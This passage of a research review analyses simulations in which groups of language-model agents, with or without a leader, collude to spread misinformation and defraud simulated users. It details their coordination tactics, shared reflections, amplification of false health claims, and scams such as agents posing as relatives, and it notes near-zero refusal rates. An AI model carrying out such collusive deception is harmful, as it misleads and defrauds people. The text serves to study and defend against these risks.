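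Huang and colleagues briefly tested faulty agents that gave out tasks, although not in their hierarchies. In a two-agent system, coding performance was 29.3 when the agent following instructions was faulty and 25.3 when the agent giving them was. In a simulated software company, the scores were 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. In both systems, performance was modestly lower when the faulty agent was the one giving out tasks. The agent that followed instructions had trouble recognising bad ones because its role was to carry them out.

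A leader can also fail without sabotage. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) reports that in four systems led by GPT-4o, human annotators traced most failures to the orchestrator, with a high of 79.0% in a document-search system. There, the orchestrator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports from the agents below it. Some of this imbalance comes from the division of labour, since the annotators attributed planning errors to the orchestrator and tool-use errors to the other agents. But a central planner's error can affect the whole team. In one case from *DynaHMRC* (2026), a study of robot teams, the planner misjudged how far the work had progressed and every robot stopped, which delayed the search for a missing object.

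A central position also helps an attacker take over the group. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) placed an attacking agent in different parts of a network and measured how often it changed the group's answer. Adding more uncompromised agents generally reduced the attacker's influence, but did not fully overcome its advantage when it was the hub of a star network. If the other members hear only from the hub, they have no independent way to learn that it is compromised.

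In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which tracks the share of a team that has adopted an error, errors spread quickly through networks that had a hub or were highly connected, and more slowly through decentralised ones. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' low figure for centralised teams. A likely explanation is that a hub stops errors it recognises but spreads those it accepts.

### Groups between command and full autonomy

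So far, "leaderless" has mostly meant agents that debate or exchange messages. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) shows that much depends on what the peers can see. In one kind of group, a coordinator assigned every agent's role. In another, agents acted in a fixed order, and each read the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or sat out. In a third, all agents chose at the same time, knowing only which roles the group had used on earlier tasks.

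In a pilot with eight agents, groups that took turns scored 0.724 on a quality scale from 0.25 to 1, compared with 0.640 for coordinated groups and 0.503 for fully autonomous groups. Agents in the fully autonomous groups duplicated each other's roles because they could not see what the others were doing. With 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, groups that took turns scored 14% higher than coordinated groups, and two other strong models gave similar results.

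Dochkina also disrupted the groups, for example by removing agents, replacing the model behind some of them or changing priorities partway through. The resilience scores followed much the same order, at 0.829 with turn-taking, 0.774 with a coordinator and 0.589 with full autonomy. Having no leader was therefore not enough to make a group robust. The turn-taking groups were also not completely self-organised, because someone else had set the order of turns.

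This is a single-author preprint, and another language model graded the work, partly on completeness and coherence. Those criteria could favour turn-taking, since later agents can fill gaps that earlier ones left. The benefit of autonomy also varied between models. When eight agents chose their own roles instead of receiving fixed ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 3.5% better and GLM-5 did 9.6% worse. Leaderless groups may not improve as models do. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models defer to each other more. It reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected very few errors, while small ones stayed more independent.

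### From ordinary tasks to collusion

If these results carry over to colluding groups, the task should matter more than whether the group has a leader. Spreading the false story about tap water is easy to split among ten accounts, so it resembles financial analysis more than Minecraft. A group with a leader and a group of communicating peers might then perform about equally well, and both much better than one account. The peers could also see their partners' finished work, in the form of public posts, before choosing their next step, which Dochkina's fully autonomous agents could not do.

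A leader would probably help the group most if it could check its members' reports against other data, such as the platform's own count of likes and shares. One confused account would then do little harm. But the leader would also be the obvious target for anyone who wanted to misdirect the group, either by feeding the leader false figures or by taking control of it.

Extending these findings from ordinary to harmful tasks is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt parts of it. Most of the benchmarks have a right answer, so duplicated work is usually wasted, whereas in an influence campaign, ten accounts repeating one claim may make it look popular. The benchmarks also have no moderators who remove accounts, and their agents have no reason to hide that they are working together. Agents may also refuse harmful work, and team structure seems to affect this in ways that cannot be seen in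 ordinary tasks. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) tested harmful requests on teams organised as stars, chains and fully connected groups, and found that the riskiest structure varied by benchmark.

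## The 2025 simulation that set leader-led agents against leaderless ones

In July 2025 Ren and colleagues published a simulation that compared groups of malicious agents with and without a leader. Unlike the experiments on ordinary tasks, it included victims, moderators and a platform between the agents and the people they wanted to reach. The groups without a leader did more harm, both when they spread false news and when they ran dishonest online shops. The direction of this result seems fairly solid within the simulation, but the reason for it is much less certain because the two kinds of group may also have differed in other ways.

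Ren and colleagues placed a group with a shared harmful goal inside a larger population that did not share it. Most earlier research on malicious agents had examined whether one bad member could spoil a team's work on coding or mathematics, while research on collusion between language models had mostly studied small groups hiding messages from an overseer.

### How OASIS works

The simulation runs on a modified version of OASIS, a system that can imitate X (formerly Twitter) or Reddit with up to a million users (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A database stores every account, post, comment, like and follow, and a log of each account's actions. A recommender chooses which posts each account sees. A language model then receives those posts, along with the account's profile and memory, and picks from 21 actions, such as liking, re-sharing, commenting, following someone or doing nothing. Each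 action changes the database, so it can alter what other accounts see next.

Each account in OASIS has 24 probabilities of being active, one for each hour of the day, and the simulator uses them to draw the accounts that act in each time step. In the original version, a time step represents three minutes.

OASIS imitates X's feed by drawing posts from two sources. It ranks posts from accounts the user follows by number of likes. It also selects posts by strangers by comparing their text with the user's profile and recent activity, and favours posts that are new or whose authors have many followers. The sample settings that Ren and colleagues published with their code use this kind of matching. A ring of accounts that like each other's posts would therefore gain most among people who already follow a member of the ring. To reach anyone else, it would need posts that match their interests.

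In its imitation of Reddit, OASIS ranks posts by a "hot score", *h*:

*h* = log₁₀(max(|*u* − *d*|, 1)) + sign(*u* − *d*) × (*t* − *t*₀) / 45,000

Here *u* and *d* are the numbers of likes and dislikes, *t* is the time of posting in seconds, and *t*₀ is a fixed date in 2005. The sign term is 1 if likes outnumber dislikes, −1 if dislikes outnumber likes, and 0 if they are equal. Because likes count logarithmically, a post with ten net likes ranks level with a post that has one net like and was posted 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later. Going from ten net likes to 100 is worth only another 12.5 hours, so a colluding group on such a platform would see quickly diminishing returns from adding members who only click "like".

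Yang and colleagues' original version of OASIS does not support groups that work together. Ren and colleagues added a way for malicious agents to share information, a record of the group's progress, and reflections in which agents review their own results.

### One turn of a malicious agent

Ren and colleagues print one turn taken by a malicious agent, account 955, near the start of a misinformation run. The recommender supplied five posts, most of them false or misleading claims about the coronavirus pandemic. One was the account's own, and none had received a like yet. The model also received its goal, its possible actions, its memory, and a record of the group's progress, which showed that two of the five posts had a handful of views and the other three had none. Neither the agent nor its partners had written any reflections yet.

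The model had to give a reason and then choose what to do. It published a new post blaming 5G for the coronavirus and followed account 910. OASIS records these actions in the database, so the new post can appear in other accounts' feeds. Simulated users who see it in later steps can like, share, argue with or ignore it.

Agents get feedback through changes in those numbers. After several steps, an agent receives a list of its past actions and how the posts involved have done since. It then writes reflections, which are up to five pieces of general advice to itself. These must be brief, concern actions it can take, and cover the shortcomings of its past actions. In the published examples, one agent decided to vary its topics and timing to avoid repetition, and another switched to quietly following and liking other accounts. The advice is added to the agent's prompt the next time it is activated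 and can also be shared with its partners.

The simulated users have a simpler routine. They see a feed, act in line with a profile and a memory, and wait for their next turn, without writing reflections or plans. The malicious agents therefore differ from these users in their means of learning as well as in their goal.

### The population and the measure of harm

By default, each run had 900 simulated users and 100 malicious agents. Most experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Every account had a gender, an age between 18 and 65, and a set of personality traits. Ren and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times.

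At each step, an account had a 10% chance of receiving an activation probability of 0.2, and otherwise its probability was zero. Each account therefore acted in 2% of steps on average, and an average of 18 simulated users and two malicious agents acted per step. Any two accounts had a 10% chance of being connected, so each account had about 100 connections, about ten of them to malicious agents.

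Several rules kept the malicious agents from succeeding by brute force. They had to remain a minority and could not act abnormally often. They had no access to the recommender's inner workings or the platform's moderation rules, and could not tamper with other agents' prompts. They could share information with one another but otherwise saw only what any user would see.

For the misinformation scenario, Ren and colleagues took posts from FakeNewsNet, a collection of real and fake news stories. The malicious agents tried to get as many users as possible to see, like and re-share the fake ones.

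In the shop scenario, honest and dishonest buyers and sellers traded fictional products. Honest buyers wanted the best product at the lowest price. Dishonest sellers wanted to earn as much as possible and could change their prices and production costs. In one published example, a dishonest seller charged 23.00 for a key rack that cost 9.20 to make, half the listed cost of making one of normal quality. Dishonest buyers helped these sellers by buying their goods, rating them highly and giving honest sellers bad reviews. Their instructions spelled out these tactics, so the scenario shows how well a group carried out a known fraud more than whether it could invent one.

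Ren and colleagues measured harm by how the simulated users responded. In the misinformation scenario they counted likes, re-shares and comments on the malicious agents' posts, and in the shop they tracked the dishonest sellers' sales volume, revenue and profit. They excluded likes and purchases by the malicious agents. This is sensible because a group could otherwise raise its score without reaching anyone.

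The measure covers only posts written by malicious agents, though, which might affect the comparison between leaders and peers. If a group promoted a false post by an ordinary user, such as a real parent who believed the tap-water story, that post's likes would not count. A leader that ordered its members to find and promote sincere believers would look ineffective, even if it was spreading the story well. It is unknown whether any leader in the simulation did this.

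### What the leader did

The leader sent all active members sub-tasks such as amplifying a certain kind of post or targeting a certain group of users. Agents without a leader decided for themselves whether to support posts in their feeds that their partners had written or reacted to.

Ren and colleagues leave out several details needed to interpret this difference. They print one set of instructions for malicious agents in the misinformation scenario, and it includes the group's progress record and other members' reflections. They print none for a leader. The table shows what the paper establishes about each kind of group.

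| Feature | With a leader | Without a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next task | The leader, from the group's overall progress | Each agent, from its own feed |
| Orders | Broadcast to active members | None |
| Recognising partners' posts | Not stated | Yes |
| Reflecting on one's own results | Yes | Yes |
| Reading partners' reflections | Not stated | Yes |
| Seeing the group's progress record | The leader does; not stated for members | Yes |

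Ren and colleagues report an experiment that removed reflection from each kind of group, so both kinds wrote reflections. Their general description suggests that all malicious agents shared what they learned, whether they coordinated through orders or by observation. If so, the groups differed mainly in whether a leader gave orders. But if only the leaderless agents read each other's reflections, they had more information to learn from, which could account for some or all of their advantage.

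It is also unclear how binding the leader's orders were. The only sign of assigned tasks in the printed examples is in the shop scenario, where a dishonest buyer could "select an existing task" or choose other actions, which is closer to an invitation than a command. The buyer in the example instead bought baby toys from an honest seller to leave a bad review. Ren and colleagues do not say whether this example came from a group with a leader.

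The researchers report that the leaderless groups "consistently caused more harm". Their charts show likes, re-shares and comments for misinformation, and sales volume, revenue and profit for the shop, but they give no figures in the text for the size of the difference. When they repeated the misinformation experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size, the leaderless groups again caused more harm. They don't report repeating the shop experiment with a second model.

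The finding held in two quite different scenarios and with two models, which counts in its favour. We would be more confident if the comparison had included a large model or more than one way of designing a leader.

### Whether diversity explains the result

Ren and colleagues attribute the leaderless groups' success to diversity. They argue that agents without a leader behave in more varied ways and explore the system more deeply, whereas a shared controller makes its agents behave more alike.

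This is plausible because the recommender matches posts to users' interests, so a group that tries many topics and tones should reach more feeds than a group that repeats one message. It would also fit Lazer and Friedman's finding that groups do better on difficult searches when their members do not all copy the same early success.

However, the paper reports no measurement comparing diversity in the two kinds of group. In the published reflections, three agents arrived at three different strategies, but the paper includes no matching set from a group with a leader. Ren and colleagues also sorted all 1,000 accounts into 20 clusters, using a program that represents the meaning of text as numbers. They highlight one cluster of mostly malicious agents, one of mostly ordinary users, and one that mixed the two. This analysis also does not separate groups with leaders from groups without them.

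The clustering does not fit well with the diversity explanation. Ren and colleagues conclude from it that malicious agents tend to cluster and share tactics, and they had expected sharing information to make the agents' behaviour more alike over time. The leaderless agents shared information too. Their behaviour may still have been more varied than that of agents under a leader, but confirming this would require measuring the variety in both groups.

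This would not be difficult to measure. Researchers could count how many topics each group's posts covered, calculate how similar the posts were to one another, and check whether the more varied groups did more harm. Even a strong correlation would not show that diversity was the cause, so an experiment that changed the leader's instructions would be more informative. One leader could give every member the same task, while another could give each member a different one. If the second leader's group did as well as the leaderless group, the handicap would come from uniform orders rather than from having a leader.

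A technical setting could also have made the groups with leaders more uniform. The sample settings published with the code set the model's temperature to zero, so it always picks the most likely next word. Two agents with the same prompt would then write nearly the same thing, and any variation would have to come from their profiles, feeds and memories. A leader's broadcast adds identical text to every active member's prompt, which would make their outputs more alike. If the main experiments used the same setting, part of the convergence that Ren and colleagues describe might disappear at a higher temperature.

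### Whether a better leader would have closed the gap

A leader has a harder job than a follower because it has to make sense of the whole group's results, decide what needs doing, and describe it clearly enough for others to act on. Ren and colleagues don't mention using a stronger model for this role, so the leader was probably no more capable than the agents it directed.

The printed examples give some idea of these limits. The dishonest seller with the key rack decided to increase sales by raising its price from 23 to 25. It also described the rack as a low-margin product, although it cost only 40% of the price to make. In the misinformation example, account 955 said it would follow users likely to engage with its content, then followed the author of a post in its own group's progress record, who was almost certainly a partner. These are single examples, and a model might do better elsewhere,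 but a leader can pass such mistakes on to every active member.

Tests on ordinary tasks also suggest that a weak leader could explain the gap in the simulation. Kim and colleagues, who used much stronger models, found only small differences between centralised and decentralised teams, and neither was consistently ahead. However, the two studies differ in many other ways that could also explain the gap. Weak followers further complicate the comparison. Dochkina found that some models did worse when they chose their own roles, so a small model might benefit from good instructions. An experiment with a strong leader and weak followers would help to separate these effects, but Ren and colleagues do not report one.

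The activation schedule may also have removed much of a leader's advantage. Research on human groups suggests that leaders help most when many members have to act at the same moment. In this simulation, an average of two of the 100 malicious agents were active in each step, and if each was drawn independently, none was active in about 13% of steps. A leader that broadcasts only to active members could never get the whole group to promote one post at once. In the tap-water example, on the same assumption, a leader that wanted nine accounts to boost the parent's story would find all nine inactive in about 83% of steps.

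The leader's method of choosing tasks might also have hurt the leader-led group. Ren and colleagues give the example of a leader that looks for topics with little engagement so that the group covers more ground. Low engagement can mean that few people have seen a post, in which case promoting it makes sense, or that people saw it and were not interested. A leader that always directs its members to neglected topics could therefore waste their effort on the least appealing stories. Leaderless agents received a similar push towards neglected posts, but they could act only on posts that the recommender had already selected as suitable for someone like them. We don't know how often this happened, but it would be possible to find out from the leader's logs.

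The experiment tested one kind of leader, running on a small model and under a schedule that suited independent work. Its results alone don't show that an operator who has a capable leading agent and can wake all its accounts at will would do better without that agent. The possibilities above don't show that leaders are better for malicious groups, either.

### How many agents it took

Ren and colleagues also varied the number of malicious agents from 1 to 100, and their two descriptions of the outcome are hard to reconcile.

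The paper's introduction reports a "phase transition", an abrupt change in behaviour at a certain group size. Adding a single malicious agent reduced misinformation, and the group increased it significantly only once it had more than ten agents. The paper suggests that a single agent's activity led the recommender to reinforce the few posts it preferred at the expense of the others. The results section instead reports that likes, re-shares and comments rose steadily as the group grew from 1 agent to 100, though each additional agent had less effect beyond intermediate sizes.

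The two accounts could both be true if harm falls when the first malicious agent arrives, rises with each further agent, and passes its original level at around ten. But that reading depends on a comparison with a platform that has no malicious agents, and the results section describes no such condition. It also describes a curve that flattens rather than one that jumps suddenly. The steady rise is the safer claim, and the results don't justify using ten agents as a threshold for when a group becomes dangerous.

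Ren and colleagues say they kept the comparison fair by holding the malicious agents' total number of interactions constant and starting every group with the same total number of posts. The simulation therefore compared one very active account with many quiet ones. Ren and colleagues attribute the quiet accounts' better results to their more diverse actions.

A simpler reason why more accounts would help, even if they behaved no differently, is that together they are connected to more users. With a 10% chance of a connection between any two accounts, one malicious agent is connected to about 10% of users. At least one of ten agents is connected to about 65% of them, and at least one of 30 to about 96%. Splitting the same posts among more accounts therefore puts some of those posts in front of many more people. Beyond about 30 agents, almost every user is already connected to at least one,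 so the gains should flatten, as Ren and colleagues observed. This calculation leaves out posts that the recommender shows to strangers, so it is at best part of the explanation. More accounts can also give a post more likes, because each account can normally like it only once.

These numbers depend on the random network that Ren and colleagues used, in which everyone has roughly the same number of connections. Real platforms have a few accounts with enormous followings and many with almost none, and Yang and colleagues tried to preserve this unevenness when they generated large populations for OASIS. The random network also matters for the comparison between leaders and peers, because it has no celebrities for a leader to identify and target.

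All the group-size experiments used leaderless groups, so they cannot show whether leaderless groups keep their advantage over leader-led ones with ten agents, the number in the tap-water example, or only have it in larger groups. A leader might do better with ten agents than with 100 because there are far fewer results to track, while ten peers would come across each other's posts less often than 100 would.

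### What reflection added

When Ren and colleagues removed reflection, the agents behaved less strategically, did less harm and adapted less well. They explain that without it an agent cannot tell whether its actions are working. Their chart covers groups with and without leaders, so agents in both kinds of group had reflection. The text gives no figures for how much worse each kind of group did without it. A larger drop in leaderless groups would support the idea that they did better because each member was learning for itself.

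In a second experiment, agents kept their own reflections but could not read their partners', which also reduced harm and adaptability. However, the charts for this experiment come only from runs in which the platform began attaching warnings to the malicious agents' posts partway through. Learning from partners what had stopped working would be especially useful at that point, so sharing might help less on a platform without warnings.

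Sharing probably mattered a good deal in this simulation because the agents acted so seldom. In a run of 100 steps, the length in the sample settings, an agent with an average activation of 0.02 would act about twice. It could learn very little from two actions, but 100 agents would take about 200 between them. Much of an individual agent's apparent improvement in skill may therefore have come from the group's experience, passed on through its partners' reflections. If so, the groups that Ren and colleagues call decentralised were quite closely connected. We can learn little from their results about agents that share only a goal and never exchange information.

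This is also why the missing detail about the groups with leaders matters. If their members did not read each other's reflections, and learned of the others' results only through the leader's orders, the comparison would partly be between groups that share everything their members learn and groups that share only what a small model broadcasts. The sensible lesson would then be to expect more harm from groups that share their experience widely, whether or not they have a leader.

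### The code and later studies

Other researchers can check some of this, more easily for leaderless groups than for groups with leaders. The project's code page, *Large-scale Multi-Agent Collusion Simulation Framework in Social Systems*, explains how to run the misinformation scenario, switch reflection and shared reflection on or off separately, and add countermeasures. It lists both forms of coordination as features, but its instructions include no setting for a leader and no script for the shop scenario. Anyone repeating the main comparison would have to find those parts in the code or rebuild them from a short description.

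If run unchanged, the sample script also creates a population a tenth the size of the one in the paper. It has 90 simulated users and 10 malicious agents, the same proportion as in the paper, and each malicious agent starts with nine false posts.

By January 2026, Ren and colleagues had revised the paper once, five days after first posting it. *When Autonomy Turns Rogue*, listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning, has the same abstract and a slightly different title, so it is not separate evidence.

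Later studies have taken up related questions without repeating the experiment. Orlando and colleagues cite it, but their orchestrator merged its members' proposals rather than assigning tasks. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) extends OASIS with private messages to study financial fraud.

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses OASIS to simulate a campaign directed by a manager that never appears on the platform. The manager receives progress summaries and sends guidance to the accounts that carry out the campaign. Most usefully here, the study compares each campaign with a matching run that has no campaign accounts, to measure how much further the simulated public moved towards the campaign's goal.

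Ren and colleagues did not fix the random numbers that determine, for instance, when each agent is awake, so their groups with and without leaders faced somewhat different conditions. Over ten runs this should not favour either kind of group, but it adds noise. A repeat could give both kinds of group the same population, network and starting posts, and add a third run with no malicious agents. It would then show how much harm each group added and settle whether a single malicious agent really reduces misinformation.

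## Simulations of an election campaign and of financial fraud

Two more simulations from autumn 2025 varied how much malicious agents could coordinate. In a political campaign, groups of agents reached somewhat more people as the researchers gave them more ways to coordinate. In financial frauds, groups found more than twice as many victims when their members could talk privately. Neither simulation included a leader that gave orders, so neither repeats Ren and colleagues' comparison, but they help show which parts of coordination cause harm.

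### One campaign under three conditions

Orlando and colleagues told ten campaign agents to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The agents' audience was 40 simulated users whose profiles were based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 American election. Half of these users sympathised with the campaign's message and half opposed it. Every account ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model about ten times the size of the one Ren and colleagues used in most of their experiments. Each run lasted 50 steps, and every account had a turn at each step.

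The researchers ran the campaign three times under each of three conditions:

- **Shared goal:** each agent knew the objective but did not know which other accounts were pursuing it.
- **Known teammates:** each agent also had the names of the other nine, and still chose its own actions.
- **Voting:** the agents knew their teammates and also agreed a common plan through the orchestrator every five steps.

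The table gives the main results. A "cascade" is a campaign post together with all the re-shares and comments that follow from it.

| Measure | Shared goal | Known teammates | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-shares by simulated users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by simulated users, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Average cascade size | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
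| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to each other's posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity between campaign agents' posts (1 = same meaning) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The prompt that listed the agents' teammates and told them to coordinate produced about 60% of the total gain in re-shares and in cascade size, but only about 40% of the gain in hashtag use. Because the prompt did both, these gains cannot be attributed to the names alone. Based on the simulation logs, the agents then appear to have coordinated by watching the feed and copying what they saw. One agent chose to re-share a post "because it has already gained engagement from several teammates".

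Better coordination did not give the campaign a broader audience. Simulated users commented no more often, and the campaign's interactions were about equally concentrated among a few users in all three conditions. But voting groups seemed to do best at getting opponents to use the hashtag. Over 80% of sympathisers had used it after seeing ten campaign posts, while opponents generally needed much more exposure. Orlando and colleagues point out that people also use hashtags to argue, so using one does not necessarily mean agreeing with it.

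Two of these measures partly count the campaign's own activity. A cascade includes re-shares and comments by teammates, and the hashtag figure covers all posts, apparently including the campaign's. The voting groups repeatedly chose to use the same key phrases consistently, so they could have raised the hashtag's share just by using it more often themselves. Re-shares by simulated users, a better guide to influence, rose by 36% when agents knew their teammates and by 59% with voting.

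Three runs per condition is also very few. In the shared-goal runs, the hashtag's share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, which is larger than the 12-point gain. For this reason, Orlando and colleagues did not test the gain for statistical significance. Some of the tests they do report compare individual comments or pairs of agents. These are not independent within a run, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels imply.

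Agents therefore probably did better when they knew their teammates, but it is less certain that voting helped further. The small size of the group may also have hidden a benefit from voting. Agents that knew their teammates had already formed 89% of the possible links among themselves, and voting groups formed the same share. A campaign of 100 agents would have more room to improve.

### Why more structure helped here

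In Ren and colleagues' simulation, the groups with less structure did more harm. The two results look contradictory, but the studies compared different things.

| | Misinformation simulation (July 2025) | Election simulation (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective groups | Peers without a leader | Groups voting through an orchestrator |
| Compared with | Groups whose leader assigned tasks | Known teammates, and agents with only a shared goal |
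| Malicious agents and simulated users | 100 and 900 | 10 and 40 |
| Main model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Accounts active per step | About 2% | All |
| Posts from strangers | Chosen to match the user's interests | Chosen at random |

The most important difference is that the orchestrator merged proposals and gave no orders. The reviews also showed every agent how the whole group was performing, so members of Orlando and colleagues' voting groups could learn much the same things from each other as Ren and colleagues' leaderless agents could. Both results would make sense if groups do more harm when every member can see what has worked for the others. A fourth condition, with the performance summaries but no vote, would help test this.

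The feed could also explain why the studies differ on whether variety helps. Ren and colleagues credited the success of leaderless groups to their more diverse behaviour. In the election simulation, the more structured groups wrote slightly more uniform posts and still reached more people. But the simulation's feed picked strangers' posts at random, so a group gained no extra reach by covering more topics, whereas it might on a platform that matches posts to users' interests.

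A common plan was also easier to make and carry out in the election simulation, where a larger model had fewer results to summarise and all ten agents could act at the next step. Finding an audience was easier too, since the platform had only 50 accounts and each received up to 100 posts per step, enough to see much of what the others had recently written.

The studies differ in too many ways to combine their results into one ranking that puts voting groups above peers and peers above groups with a leader. Orlando and colleagues show that some central coordination can help a campaign, or at least need not hurt it. Their experiment doesn't show whether a leader that gives orders would have the same effect.

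### Simulated fraud with private messages

A false story can spread entirely in public, but fraud usually moves into private conversation before any money changes hands. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (published by Qibing Ren, Zhijie Zheng and colleagues in November 2025 and presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026) added private conversation to OASIS. It shares several authors with the July study.

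The simulation covered 28 kinds of fraud, including fake lotteries, bogus charities, romance scams and worthless investments. Ten malicious agents, starting with 140 fraudulent posts, tried to get money from 100 simulated users. They had to attract a user's attention in public, build trust in private messages, and then ask for a payment. Users could reply, ignore them, warn others or send money. Unlike in the July study, every account acted at every step. The malicious agents all had the same goal and could recognise each other's posts, but nobody appointed a leader.

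The researchers measured success in two ways:

- **Population fraud rate** = simulated users defrauded ÷ all simulated users.
- **Conversation fraud rate** = private conversations that end in fraud ÷ all private conversations between malicious agents and simulated users.

A group can score high on one measure and low on the other. Agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 64.0% of their private conversations but defrauded 17% of users. Agents running on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, succeeded in a similar share of conversations, 60.2%, but defrauded 41% of users. The population rate of fraud is the better measure of total harm because it also depends on how many people the group reached.

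### What a private channel added

The most relevant experiment tested malicious agents with and without private coordination. With DeepSeek-R1, the population fraud rate rose from 17% to 41% when the agents could coordinate privately, and the conversation fraud rate rose from 35.0% to 60.2%.

The channel raised the success rate per conversation by a factor of 1.7 and the number of victims by a factor of 2.4. More persuasive conversations therefore explain only part of the increase in victims. The agents must also have held more conversations, spread their successes over more people, or drawn more payments directly from public posts.

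Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), which assesses seven kinds of risk from AI models, had already reported the same experiment with the same figures, so it does not count as a second confirmation. It adds that the channel let an agent read its past chats with its partners before acting and ask a particular partner for advice or help. The report rates the other six risks as green, yellow or red but gives collusion no rating, because the danger depends on people and institutions as well as on what a model can do. It also acknowledges that the simulation may leave out obstacles found on real platforms, such as identity checks.

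The experiment switched off information sharing and joint planning together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. One agent might tell another which users seem trusting, suggest a better argument, or join a conversation to vouch for its partner. These tactics require different defences. A platform could look for several accounts endorsing one another to the same person, but would find it harder to notice advice passed outside the platform.

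The experiment also shows that a group can become much more harmful without anyone appointing a leader, although an agent may still act as one. In one published example, a DeepSeek-R1 agent privately directed its accomplices to pose as relatives or authorities to make a scam look more credible or urgent. The accomplices also suggested their own tactics and started new conversations with victims.

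Leavitt's wheel groups also acquired leaders that nobody had appointed, but in those groups the leader was the only person who could write to everyone, whereas in the fraud simulation any agent could message any other. *When AI Agents Collude Online* presents its case of an unappointed leader as an illustration and does not say how common such leaders were. If they were common, the most successful groups in the simulation had leaders even though their instructions did not assign any. Counting the orders in each agent's messages, and how often other agents followed them, would show how common these leaders were.

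### How much the results vary by chance

Several experiments in the benchmark used ten malicious agents running on DeepSeek-V3 against 100 users running on Qwen2.5-32B. Their population fraud rates differ:

| Experiment | Population fraud rate |
|---|---|
| Comparison of models | 11% |
| Comparison of malicious-to-user ratios | 12% |
| Test of larger populations, after 50 steps | 13% |
| Test of larger populations, after 100 steps | 18% |
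| Analysis of supportive comments, and countermeasure tests | 15% |

Longer runs explain part of the range, as the rise from 13% to 18% shows. Chance could explain the rest. With 100 users, each victim adds one percentage point. If every user independently had a 14% chance of being defrauded, the standard deviation would be √(100 × 0.14 × 0.86), or about 3.5 victims, so results between 11 and 18 would not be unusual. The true variation is probably greater, because users see the same posts and meet the same scammers.

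By the same calculation, a gap of less than about ten points between two single runs could easily be chance. Averaging over several runs would lower that threshold, but it would also make the different rates reported for the same setting harder to explain. The 24-point effect of the private channel is well above the ten-point threshold, but small differences between models and some of the changes reported in the countermeasure tests are not.

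The conversation rate may rest on even less data. One table shows how many users had private contact with one, two or three DeepSeek-V3 agents, which adds up to 24 agent-user pairs. Eleven successes out of 24 would give the 45.8% that the paper reports. If the figure comes from those pairs, one more success would have raised it by about four points. The paper also reports 45.8% beside population rates of 11%, 12% and 15%, which suggests that the researchers reused the result of one run.

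### Differences between models

The table shows results for some of the models that played the malicious agents. All of them are now more than a year old.

| Malicious agents' model | Population fraud rate | Conversation fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 45.8% |
| o4-mini | 6% | 44.4% |
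| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2% | 0% |

Only DeepSeek-R1 clearly differs from all the other models. Claude Sonnet 4's rate is uncertain because the published results conflict. Shanghai AI Lab reports 11%, which matches a safety score in the benchmark's appendix. Some victims sent money in response to a public post, so Llama and Qwen2.5 agents could defraud a few users without succeeding in any private conversation.

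*When AI Agents Collude Online* concludes that fraud performance correlates strongly with general capability. The evidence for this is moderate at best, with a correlation of about 0.5 between capability score and population fraud rate across the 17 models and settings tested. Less capable models were consistently poor at fraud, but the four with the highest capability scores defrauded anywhere from 5% to 41% of users. Capability may be necessary for this kind of fraud but not sufficient.

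Refusals explain little of the difference. Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, but the other models almost always took part in the fraud. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, described as the most conservative, refused only 0.3% of the time. Safety training that works when a person asks a chatbot for help with a scam evidently did not carry over to agents acting on a simulated platform.

Public activity probably explains more. DeepSeek-R1 agents wrote 1,548 comments, compared with 193 by GPT-4o agents. New comments gave the fraudulent posts a fresh timestamp, which moved them back into users' feeds. This advantage would have been smaller on a platform that did not treat a post as new when someone commented on it. Posting a lot was not enough, since Qwen2.5-72B agents wrote more posts than DeepSeek-R1 agents but defrauded almost nobody.

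The paper also argues that DeepSeek-R1 agents colluded more than DeepSeek-V3 agents. About 15% of the R1 agents' posts received a comment from a partner, compared with 9% for V3, and 41% of users had private contact with at least two R1 agents, compared with 6% for V3.

The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek-R1 agents reached 75% of users while DeepSeek-V3 agents reached 16%. If ten agents made the same number of contacts but chose users at random, two or more agents would contact about 43% of users with DeepSeek-R1 and about 2% with DeepSeek-V3. The DeepSeek-R1 result is therefore close to what we would expect if the agents chose their targets independently. Four or more agents contacted 12% of users, about twice the share that chance would produce, which hints that the agents coordinated some of their targeting. The experiment with the private channel is much better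 evidence that coordination mattered.

### More users and larger groups

When ten malicious DeepSeek-V3 agents faced more users, the population fraud rate fell from 12.0% with 100 users to 7.5% with 200 and 1.4% with 500. The researchers conclude that a lower proportion of malicious agents reduces harm. However, those rates amount to 12, 15 and 7 victims, so doubling the population from 100 to 200 did not reduce the number of people defrauded.

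The drop to seven victims among 500 users is harder to explain. The agents' conversation fraud rate also fell, from about 45% to 20.6%, so they were less persuasive as well as more thinly spread. With so few victims, the drop might not recur in a second run.

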